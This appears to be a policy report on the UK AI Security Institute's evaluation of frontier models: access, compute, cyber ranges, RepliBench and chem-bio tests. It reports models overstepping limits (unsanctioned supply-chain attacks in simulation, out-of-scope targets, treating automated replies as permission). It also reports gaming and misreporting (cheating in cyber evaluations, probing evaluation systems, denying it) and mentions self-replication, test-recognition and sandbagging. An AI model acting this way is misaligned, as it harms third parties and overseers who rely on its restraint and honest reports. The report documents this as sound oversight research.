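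The paper does not explain how the researchers accessed the models, but several details suggest that the developers ran them. For one comparison, the team had to use the released version of Opus 4.5 because of "availability issues" with the snapshot. A team with its own copy would be less likely to have that problem. The researchers could read the Claude models' full reasoning but not GPT-5's, which was sometimes returned encrypted. They also needed a closed model to run the test, since Sonnet 4.5 played the user and simulated the tools' responses.

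OpenAI withheld part of GPT-5's reasoning, which limited what AISI could learn. The team counted how often each model mentioned that it might be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned first, and the Opus 4.5 snapshot in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did. It may have been less suspicious, or it may have mentioned its suspicions only in the reasoning that AISI could not see. More computing power in Bristol would not have settled which explanation was right, and the researchers warn that they had less visibility into GPT-5's reasoning.

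AI Tech Connect also misidentifies the model running the test as Sonnet 4.6 and refers to 270 scenarios and eight rewritten codebases that do not appear in the paper. Its broader claim holds for open-weight models, which AISI can run on Isambard-AI without the developer's involvement. But AISI had begun testing unreleased closed models by February 2024, well over a year before the full machine opened, and there is no sign that the opening changed where those models run.

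In June 2026 the US government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing both from all its customers, including Americans. Isambard-AI could not have kept Fable 5 available to AISI, because Anthropic had the only copies of the weights. Hazell, who works for the Bristol centre, called the episode "the entire case for sovereign AI". It is a good argument for having alternatives to American models, and he lists open models among the things Britain needs.

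Whether AISI could persuade a developer to put its model weights on Isambard-AI for a test would depend partly on the machine's security, which is better than one might expect of a university computer. Alam and colleagues describe a system in which users log in with several forms of identification and get access for a limited time. Administrators use a separate network, an outside company monitors for threats around the clock, and staff can cut off a suspicious user at once. The design also allows for an externally managed "kill switch".

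Even so, a developer that guards its model weights against theft would need a strong reason to send them to Isambard-AI, a computer in Bristol shared by university groups and start-ups. The British government sorts its information into three security tiers, and Alam and colleagues wrote that only the lowest, Official, applied to Isambard-AI, because it is a national research resource. Its designers also could not readily separate users with virtual machines, the usual method, without slowing the hardware, so they built their own arrangement. That description dates from 2024, when only the first phase was running, and security may have improved since. AISI would probably still do better to ask for a dedicated, more secure system, or for supervised access on the developer's premises.

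### Why tests need more and more tokens

AISI's dependence on developers' computers has mattered more as tests have grown longer. Evaluators usually cap how many tokens a model can use on a task, to keep tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025 the cap did little harm, because most models got stuck early and extra tokens didn't help them. Working with the security company Irregular, AISI then found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger on hacking tasks.

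A later, larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), gave models far more tokens than usual on seven benchmarks. The researchers ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and added AISI's existing results from two hacking benchmarks. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition. When an attempt grew too long for the model's context window, the model summarised its earlier work and continued. It could also submit up to 999 answers, and in one of the two conditions it was told whether each answer was right.

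The extra tokens were very valuable on some benchmarks and nearly worthless on others:

| Benchmark | Top of the usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
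| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

AISI's own summary of the work, *More compute, more capability*, reports a more striking result for software, with performance rising by about 25% as the budget grew from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Both results can be true because other evaluators already allow well over a million tokens on the two software benchmarks, so most of the gain comes within budgets already in use. A tester would badly underestimate a model by stopping at 1 million tokens, but probably not by stopping at 10 million. The FrontierMath result is less certain than it looks because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems and the gain varied widely between models.

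Large token budgets matter most in AISI's hacking tests. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in its capture-the-flag suite only when given 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. All ten models AISI tried on the suite were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token cap, so even those scores underestimate their ability. AISI also runs The Last Ones, a simulated corporate-style attack with 32 steps that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

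AISI suggests an explanation. In its hacking tasks, and in software tasks from METR, an agent needs more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these tend to be the ones a security institute most wants to know about. AISI calculated that the best models could complete hacking tasks of about two hours with 80% reliability when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of about 14 hours when given 50 million.

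The study's scoring was generous, counting an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was right. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. In the hacking tests, the models also learned when they had succeeded. That seems fair for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. Such scoring would be a poor guide to medicine, where a patient can't pick the best of several diagnoses. But the researchers used one simple scaffold for everything, so a determined user with better tools might get better results.

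AISI therefore needs many more tokens from the developer's machines to test a closed model properly than it did in 2024, so the developer's rate limits matter more. Isambard-AI would help with the same test on an open-weight model, and it can host an open-weight grader, but it can't do any of the closed model's computing.

### Stopping a test early

Testing institutes can reduce what they need from developers by cutting unnecessary runs. Evaluators usually decide in advance how many times to repeat each question, so they keep repeating some questions after the results are clear. AISI has released optstop, a free add-on to Inspect that ends parts of an evaluation when further runs would add little information. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how it does this.

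As results come in, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that probably contains the model's true score. It stops when the range is narrow enough, which a tester might set at 5 percentage points, or 2.5 points either way. It can also stop if the range stops shrinking before then. It makes these decisions for single questions and for groups of questions, using results from the whole group to improve its estimate. The questions need to come in random order, because starting with the easy ones would give a misleading early score.

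Stopping early is riskiest when a model rarely succeeds. If a model succeeds at a harmful task once in 200 tries, a tester who stops after 50 will probably miss it. When the estimated success rate drops below 1%, optstop treats the range as five times wider than it is, so the test runs longer.

Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, with three kinds of scoring and three levels of performance. Each setting had about 2,000 planned runs. He let them all finish, then checked what the score would have been if optstop had ended the test. It would have cut the number of runs by between 57% and 97% and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points. In the most extreme case, 54 runs gave nearly the same score as about 2,000.

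These are impressive savings, but the conditions suited optstop. Pilditch repeated every question ten times, which left many runs to cut, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that a leaner test would save less. He also used public benchmarks with fairly short answers. None of the nine settings had a success rate low enough to trigger optstop's extra caution, which he tested separately. Most importantly, optstop reduces the number of runs but not their length. If AISI gives a model five attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens each, there are few runs to drop, and dropping one could mean missing the only success. So optstop is likely to help most with large sets of short questions, for which the computing needed was already manageable.

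### What a billion tokens costs, and who pays

If AISI ran a hard hacking test ten times on a closed model, with each run using 100 million tokens, it would use a billion tokens in total. Developers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, so the bill depends on the mix. The ten runs would cost $5,000 at an assumed average of $5 per million tokens, or $25,000 at $25 per million. The lower total is $500 a run, in line with Pilditch's remark that single tasks in some agent benchmarks use tokens worth hundreds of dollars.

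Running a whole suite costs more. AISI's capture-the-flag suite has 71 tasks, and five attempts at each, capped at 50 million tokens per attempt, could use up to 17.75 billion tokens. At $5 per million, that is about $89,000 for one model. The actual cost would be lower, because an attempt ends when the model finds the flag. A university group might not be able to afford this, but it is a modest expense for a government institute whose predecessor started with £100 million, even if the institute has to repeat the tests for every important release.

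It is less clear who pays for the tokens AISI uses in its tests. AISI built its Connect layer partly to control the cost of using outside companies' models, which suggests that it pays for at least some of them. When it released the Playbook, AISI did not say whether developers also give it free credits. Credits would save public money, but they would also let the company being tested decide how thorough the test could be. A small allowance would cut off the longest tasks and make the model look safer than it is.

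AISI could avoid that by buying its own tokens, at least for a model that is on sale. Unreleased models and versions with their safeguards off have no list price, so the developer decides how many tokens AISI can have for them, whatever AISI is willing to pay.

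## The tests AISI built, and what they need from developers

Software and computing power are little use to AISI without good tests. AISI has written tests of hacking, the abilities a model would need to copy itself to other computers, and knowledge and skill in chemistry and biology. It owns these tests and can run them on any model it can access. How much it needs from the developer depends mostly on how new the model is and how likely it is to refuse.

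### The Last Ones and other cyber ranges

In 2023 AISI tested hacking ability by questioning models in a chat. It then moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, which it sorts into levels from "technical non-expert" to "expert". According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time by late 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Before April 2025 no model could complete an expert-level task. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

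Each of these challenges tests one skill, whereas an attack on a company takes dozens of steps across many computers. AISI built The Last Ones to test whether a model can combine such steps to get through a simulated company network and steal data from a protected database. McFadyen and colleagues explain that the 32 steps fall into nine milestones, so a model that never reaches the database is still scored on how far it got. The model works through a simple agent with standard security-testing tools. The comparison with people is rough because AISI only estimated the 20 hours a human expert would need.

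In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

With only ten attempts per version, the gap of 6 successes to 3 between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be chance. If they were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap at least that wide would turn up about 37% of the time. The better evidence of improvement comes from Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, which centres on the computers that control industrial equipment. The first version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never completed the range, while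 the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI had the newer version only because Anthropic supplied it. It was a checkpoint, a snapshot of a model saved during development, and it arrived after AISI published its first results. AISI concluded that ability can jump without a new release. An institute that waits for releases would miss such jumps, and it can't find out from the outside that a better checkpoint exists.

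Neither range has active defenders, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. It also warned that undefended ranges would soon stop showing differences between the best models, and started work on harder ones.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the hardest of the new ranges, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review its security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The model's goal is to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. Unlike The Last Ones, which contains weaknesses that its designers planted for the model to find, Zero Energy has proper security controls and no planted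 route to that goal.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and used $168 worth of tokens.

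Several test conditions limit what these results show. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. The range had automated protection on its computers but no security team watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off one important Windows defence because it worked badly inside the simulation. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same access and still failed, so the mistake probably doesn't explain the gap between the models. But it does weaken the claim that the successful models broke into a well-protected network from outside. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test starting from outside and inside the network separately in the next version.

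Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, citing another outlet, that the NCSC's reviewers had not found a complete route to the goal. It would be unfair to conclude from this that the models are better than the NCSC, because reviewing a design is much easier to get wrong than attacking the finished network for 15 hours. A timed attempt by human attackers would be a fairer comparison.

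### The cyber time horizon

AISI also condenses its hacking results into one number, the cyber time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, however long the model takes. AISI mostly uses a reliability of 80%. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its suite and used experts' estimates for the others. It then uses a model's successes and failures to work out how long a task can be before the model's success rate drops below 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

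To measure progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then in a year it grows by a factor of:

2^(12/*d*)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the doubling time, *d*, was 8 months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model AISI left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a one-off jump. METR's software tasks give a similar doubling time of 4.2 months, which lends AISI's estimate some support because METR made its tasks separately.

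The measure was already close to failing by then. Only six tasks in the suite take a human eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and few of the six have timed human baselines. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. A horizon marks the point where a model begins to fail too often, so AISI can't locate it if the model hardly fails. AISI therefore limits each task to 2.5 million tokens, which keeps scores below the maximum and comparable with those of older models. That limit is sensible for drawing a trend, but the ranges, where the token limit is 40 times higher, are a better guide for a government that wants to know what an attacker could do.

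### RepliBench

AISI published RepliBench in the spring of 2025. It measures whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running without human help. This possibility worries researchers because nobody could then simply switch the model off. Testing the whole process would be dangerous if the model succeeded, so RepliBench breaks it into four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's weights, installing them on a new machine, and staying there. It has 86 tasks in 20 families.

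The best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest version of each task counted. It could rent computers from a cloud company, for example, but had trouble with identity checks. The scores are for the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, which is a generous standard. If a model succeeds with probability *p* each time, that chance is:

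1 − (1 − *p*)^10

A model that succeeds in 7% of its attempts would therefore score about 52%. That score overstates the danger if one failed attempt would alert someone. A model would need every ability in the chain to copy itself, so passing 15 families does not mean it is three-quarters of the way to replicating. Human baselines matter less here than for hacking, since the danger is that a model can do these things at all.

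RepliBench requires fairly little from developers. Testers can use a stand-in file instead of the real weights, and API access is enough to test a model already on the market. They need the developer's help to test a model before release, when a warning would be most useful, or to stop refusals from hiding what the model can do.

### Chemistry and biology

AISI's quickest tests in chemistry and biology are question sets. Software puts hundreds of questions to a model and marks the answers automatically, a method AISI described in September 2024. In the institute's first results, published in May 2024, leading models answered more than 600 private questions about as well as people with PhD-level training.

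Someone may know every answer in such a test and still be unable to carry out an experiment. AISI's long-form tasks, introduced in late 2024, come closer to practical work by treating the model as a scientific assistant and asking it for extended help. Correct answers can take many forms, so AISI marks them as it does other open-ended questions, using the experts' rubrics and a grading model. A grading model biased towards long or confident answers could distort the results. AISI later published a statistical method for estimating the grader's reliability while answering the study's main question.

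AISI reported that by the end of 2025 models were rapidly overtaking expert baselines in the areas it tested. Comparing models with experts becomes less informative once the models do better, much as it did for the hacking tasks. Beating an expert on a written test also doesn't establish that a model could guide a beginner through laboratory work, so AISI needs human uplift studies to test that.

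Some of AISI's newer work tests what models can do with biological software. In October 2026 it published a study of whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting who can download them offers less protection than it appears to. Another study published that day found that removing hazardous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked well as a safeguard, although further training could undo it.

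Access to a version of the model with its safeguards off probably matters more in these subjects than in any others. Without it, AISI can have excellent questions and experts and still learn mainly how well the developer's filters work.

### A worked case: GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI's September 2026 study of GPT-6 Astra shows what the institute contributes to a test and what the developer contributes. During recent tests, including AISI's own, AI agents had attacked real software projects, and AISI wanted to know whether Astra would do the same. It gave the model an ordinary hacking test and watched whether it would go beyond the test's targets to launch supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on.

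AISI couldn't responsibly let GPT-6 Astra attempt supply-chain attacks on the real internet, so it used Petri, a tool that has one model probe another. Language models simulated everything Astra encountered, including the websites and the people. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that none of the model's actions reached the real world. AISI chose the scenarios, wrote the instructions, decided what counted as an attack, and reviewed the transcripts.

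OpenAI gave AISI access to Astra before its public release, with its cyber classifiers turned off. If the classifiers had been on, AISI might have learned that they worked but not what the model would attempt. Without early access, it might have learned nothing before the release.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried a supply-chain attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets outside that scope, so vague instructions can't explain all of the behaviour.

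Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It got an automatic reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a person given that reply would have some excuse for going ahead, and a firm refusal might have stopped Astra more often. But a model that treats an ambiguous reply as permission to attack strangers' software is not safe to leave unsupervised.

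AISI could see this only because it had access to at least some of Astra's reasoning, which OpenAI also controls. The table compares the study with AISI's other tests.

| Test | AISI and its partners supplied | The developer supplied | What AISI would lose without the developer's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Network, milestones, agent and estimate of human time | For Mythos Preview, an early version and then a newer checkpoint | Results before release, and any sign of a better checkpoint |
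| Zero Energy | Network, security design and goal | For GPT-6.2 Astra, a pre-release version with cyber safeguards off | A measure of ability that filters do not distort |
| RepliBench | Tasks, stand-in systems and scoring | API access, and ideally a version that does not refuse | Mostly time, because released models can take the test |
| Chemistry and biology | Questions, rubrics and expert baselines | API access, and ideally a version that does not refuse | Much of what the model knows about dangerous subjects |
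| Astra simulation | Scenarios, instructions and analysis | The pre-release model, classifiers off, and at least some reasoning | Early warning, and evidence of what the model attempts when nothing blocks it |

An institute can build simple agents, like those AISI used for The Last Ones and the time horizon, without a developer's advice on elicitation. But the results from these agents are minimums. AISI said that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could all have improved the results on Zero Energy. The developer's engineers are well placed to say by how much.

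### Tests that become too easy

A test saturates, or stops being informative, when the best models get nearly everything right. AISI's hacking tests have saturated quickly. Within about a month of a model first completing The Last Ones, a newer version of that model was completing it more often than not. Zero Energy was solved the first time AISI tried the two Astra models on it.

Saturated tests can also hide large improvements. Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on token budgets, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra scored 100% on the company's short network-attack challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%. On Zero Energy, Astra scored 100% and Sol scored zero. Someone who saw only the short-challenge results might have thought the models nearly equal.

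AISI therefore has to keep replacing its tests, and it does so with outside help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), SpecterOps brought experience of attacking company networks to Zero Energy, and AISI developed its series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. In November 2024, AISI also offered bounties to outsiders for new evaluations and agent scaffolds. This help doesn't compromise AISI's independence from the companies it tests. But having a good set of tests today guarantees little for next year. Zero Energy took five months of work and produced one very informative result, and AISI now has to make the range harder.

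### Models that recognise a test

Help Net Security reports that AISI saw one main limitation in its Astra study, which was that the model may have spotted signs that its surroundings were simulated. Astra might then have behaved better than it would in reality because it suspected that someone was watching, or worse because it thought nobody could get hurt. AISI reviewed the transcripts and earlier incidents, and concluded only that the behaviour was possible outside a simulation.

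In tests of ability, it is less of a problem if a model recognizes that it is being tested. A model in The Last Ones is told to hack the network, and gains nothing by pretending that the network is real. It could still do badly on purpose, which AISI found hard to detect in its study of sandbagging. But tests of how a model tends to behave depend on a convincing setting, which AISI has to keep improving as models get better at noticing flaws. Developers could help by providing examples of real use, since they see far more of it than any government does.

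### Cheating

Models can also get the right answer by cheating, which AISI defines as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not the model means to deceive anyone. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked for this had tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations. Some searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked a computer that was not the target, or probed the evaluation software in case it revealed the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that there were five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%.

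AISI used a language model to read the transcripts and find these attempts. Staff adjusted it several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples they had found by hand. It may still miss some cheating, so the rates are minimums. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, and AISI suspects that how a company trains its model matters more than ability alone.

Asking the models about their cheating was not much use, because they didn't reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning was only somewhat more helpful. In some cases it showed a model considering whether an action was cheating and going ahead anyway, but models often cheated without mentioning it there. AISI could not include GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 in this part of the analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning. It did quote the raw reasoning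 of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, so OpenAI had evidently begun to allow more access for at least one model. More access does not always help, though. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much to reason before each action, and it rarely wrote any reasoning before the actions that AISI classed as cheating.

Before AISI publishes a capability result, its staff read the transcripts to check that cheating by the model has not inflated the score. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, cheating has not inflated any published result. It cannot be certain, because its staff could have missed some cases. The checking takes time, and AISI warns that it could become difficult to do properly if developers release models faster and want results sooner.

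AISI seems to have been less worried than it should have been by one case, in which a model was given a misconfigured evaluation that was impossible to solve. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, and AISI tightened its security. AISI had protected its own systems well but had not yet applied the lesson to other people's when it published this account on 21 July, four days before agents began acting against outsiders in the July incident.

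### Would developers' own tests have been enough?

Without these tests, AISI would have had to rely more on system cards, the reports in which developers describe a model's abilities, risks and test results. But Irregular and METR also test frontier models, anyone can run public benchmarks, and AISI could have paid a contractor to do everything. The fair comparison is therefore between AISI's tests and a mixture of developers' reports and private evaluations.

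That mixture would have given roughly the right answer to the basic question of whether GPT-6 Astra was dangerous in a hacker's hands. Diario TI notes that OpenAI puts both Astra models at the critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Irregular concluded that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, whereas AISI saw both Astra models take control of a network that AISI described as hardened. The two results need not conflict, given the defences that Zero Energy lacked. Irregular also measured evasion, which Zero Energy could not, and Astra scored 52% on those challenges, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

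AISI's own tests mattered more for assessing how Astra behaves. OpenAI wrote that its alignment evaluations found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both can be true, since OpenAI was describing behaviour across many tests and AISI was describing one failure under conditions likely to provoke it. Still, a minister who read only OpenAI's statement would have been more reassured than the evidence justified.

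OpenAI was fairly open about the limits of its evidence. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting. It also clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training. This matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training but behave worse elsewhere. An outside institute with private tests can check for this in ways a developer can't easily.

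AISI can also run the same test on models from competing companies. It ran The Last Ones on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with the same steps and scoring, so readers can compare the results. Developers choose their own tests for their own system cards, and have no particular reason to make a rival's model look good. Such comparisons depend on several companies taking part. AISI's published Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, and AISI said only that it expected to test other companies' models in future.

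Without its own tests, AISI would have known less about how models behave and would have had trouble comparing companies, though it would not have been helpless. The Astra study is the best example, but a slightly uncomfortable one for an institute that wants to be independent. AISI could contradict the impression OpenAI had given because OpenAI had handed over the model early and switched off the classifiers. The public did not see AISI's findings until 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI published its system card on 3 September.

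## Staff, money and knowledge of how models work

AISI has hired people who can design and run good tests. It has more trouble hiring people who know why a particular closed model behaves as it does, because most of them still work for its developer. AISI tries to fill this gap by recruiting from developers and doing research with them.

### Staff and budget

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew quickly. In February 2024 it reported that it had taken on 23 researchers since October, and by May it had more than 30. In its annual report for the year to March 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT (2026), said AISI had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models. Total headcount is higher because AISI also employs people in policy, operations and strategy. Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* says the institute grew from dozens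 to hundreds of staff in about two years.

AISI's planned budget did not grow in the same way. DSIT (2025) allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, which it described as funding to maintain current operations. A flat budget buys less each year as salaries rise, and AISI's tests now use far more tokens than they did in 2024. Mint's *AI oversight* lists the £240 million total for those four years alongside the annual budget, as though AISI had received both.

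In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, gave AISI another £120 million in his Budget, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reports that the Treasury wants the money to go towards standards that guard against AI's risks. If the government spread it evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, AISI would have £100 million a year instead of £60 million.

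Pay is a harder problem. AISI's £60 million comes to £300,000 for each of 200 staff, but that has to cover contractors and other running costs as well as salaries. The leading AI companies can offer their most sought-after researchers much more. AISI therefore has to compete on other things, and in recruiting it has promoted its mission, computing power and priority access to top models. It also opened an office in San Francisco in 2024, partly to hire there. If developers stopped giving AISI early access, recruitment would probably become harder too, because some researchers join to work on models they couldn't otherwise see.

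### Who joined and who left

Several of AISI's research leaders came from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. AISI says that Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, its research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

Its directors have had closer ties to government. The first, Oliver Ilott, was a civil servant who had worked in the Prime Minister's office. Adam Beaumont, who followed him as interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Henry de Zoete, a start-up founder and government adviser who helped set up the institute, took over in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

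The best-known leavers did not go to developers. Ilott was promoted to run AI policy at DSIT, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported, and Beaumont returned to GCHQ. Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on AISI's strategy, left to run the Cooperative AI Foundation. J.J. Allaire, who led the development of Inspect, founded Meridian Labs and still works on Inspect there. But three of these four were managers, and one would expect developers to attract researchers more strongly. Their moves are therefore little evidence of how many AISI researchers leave for OpenAI or Anthropic.

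Staff movement between the institute and developers has drawbacks as well as benefits. A researcher from OpenAI knows how a frontier company works, which problems it takes seriously and what to ask for, but may also be inclined to trust former colleagues. Someone who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to annoy it. If this pressure exists, it has not stopped AISI from publishing unfavourable findings about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

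### What AISI can hire, and what it can't

A government can hire software engineers, statisticians, security specialists and biologists, as AISI has. AISI has its own methods for analysing evaluation results and for checking how reliable a grading model is. Its red team has also created an automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that AISI says can generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In some fields AISI may know more than the developers. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes testing for national security risks as dependent on expertise "uniquely held" by bodies such as AISI and the US centre. Companies tend to praise their partners when announcing a partnership, but the claim is plausible where the expertise rests on secret intelligence.

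Other knowledge belongs to the developer. It knows what data it trained the model on, and so whether the model has already seen questions like AISI's. It knows what it changed between two versions, which might explain a sudden jump in scores. It has the results of its internal tests, including the failures. After months of work, its engineers also know how to get the best performance from this particular model.

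Hiring from developers helps less here. Leung and Irving joined AISI long before OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, so they can't know from experience what went into it. Even a recent recruit's knowledge would start to go out of date once they left the developer, and former employers usually expect recruits to keep secrets.

AISI ran into this limit after the July 2026 incident. In October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack. AISI had designed the test and had the transcripts, so it was well placed to work out what the agent did and what might have prompted it. But it would need Anthropic's help to trace the behaviour to something in the model's training.

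### How a good model gets a bad score

Suppose a developer has trained a model to run commands and edit files with one set of tools, and AISI's agent gives it a different set. The model knows just as much about hacking, but it makes more slips. With the familiar tools it completes each step correctly 97% of the time, and with the unfamiliar ones 90% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) If the model has to get every step right, and a slip at one step doesn't affect the others, its chance of finishing a task of *n* steps is:

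*p*^*n*

where *p* is its chance of getting one step right.

| Length of task | Familiar tools | Unfamiliar tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 97% | 90% |
| 10 steps | 74% | 35% |
| 32 steps | 38% | 3% |

Over a 32-step attack, a difference of 7 percentage points in the success rate on each step separates a model that often finishes from one that hardly ever does. If AISI gave the model ten attempts, it would have about a 30% chance of finishing at least once with the unfamiliar tools and about a 99% chance with the familiar ones. Real agents can often notice a mistake and try again, so the gap would usually be smaller.

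The AI Security Institute (AISI) might discover the problem without the developer's help. Its staff could read the transcripts, notice many badly formed commands and try other tools on a separate set of practice tasks. In July 2025 AISI published a protocol for running such elicitation experiments rigorously. But this takes time, and some causes are harder to spot. AISI also adjusts settings such as temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are, and a poor choice may leave no obvious trace in a transcript. An engineer at the developer might be able to give AISI the right setting in one phone call.

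Not knowing how a model works casts doubt mainly on low scores. If a model completes an attack in a test, AISI doesn't need the developer to confirm that it can. So the institute can warn the public on its own much more confidently than it can reassure them.

### The agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft

In December 2025 AISI added a research partnership to the testing it had done with Google DeepMind since November 2023. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes the company's side of the partnership. Google DeepMind shares proprietary models, data and ideas with AISI, staff from both hold technical discussions, and the two publish results together. The two organisations planned to study how to monitor a model's written reasoning, how models affect people socially and emotionally, and how AI might change the economy.

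The partnership is part of a broader agreement with the British government. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company gives AISI priority technical access to its frontier models and exchanges information on what they can do, including signs that AI progress is speeding up. This information would be especially useful to an institute that has to start building a test months before it needs one. The memorandum lasts 36 months, is voluntary, has no legal force and creates no financial commitments.

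AISI shares data and ideas in return. It can also offer Google DeepMind experience in designing tests, and its approval has some value. William Isaac of Google DeepMind told Fortune that AISI was "the crown jewel of all of the safety institutes."

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and Microsoft announced a partnership in May 2026. Microsoft contributes experience of building AI systems and running them at a very large scale, and AISI contributes its knowledge of security risks. According to AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, they plan to work on methods for testing dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, and to study how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. Microsoft's parallel agreement with the US centre covers shared datasets and procedures for trying to make models fail.

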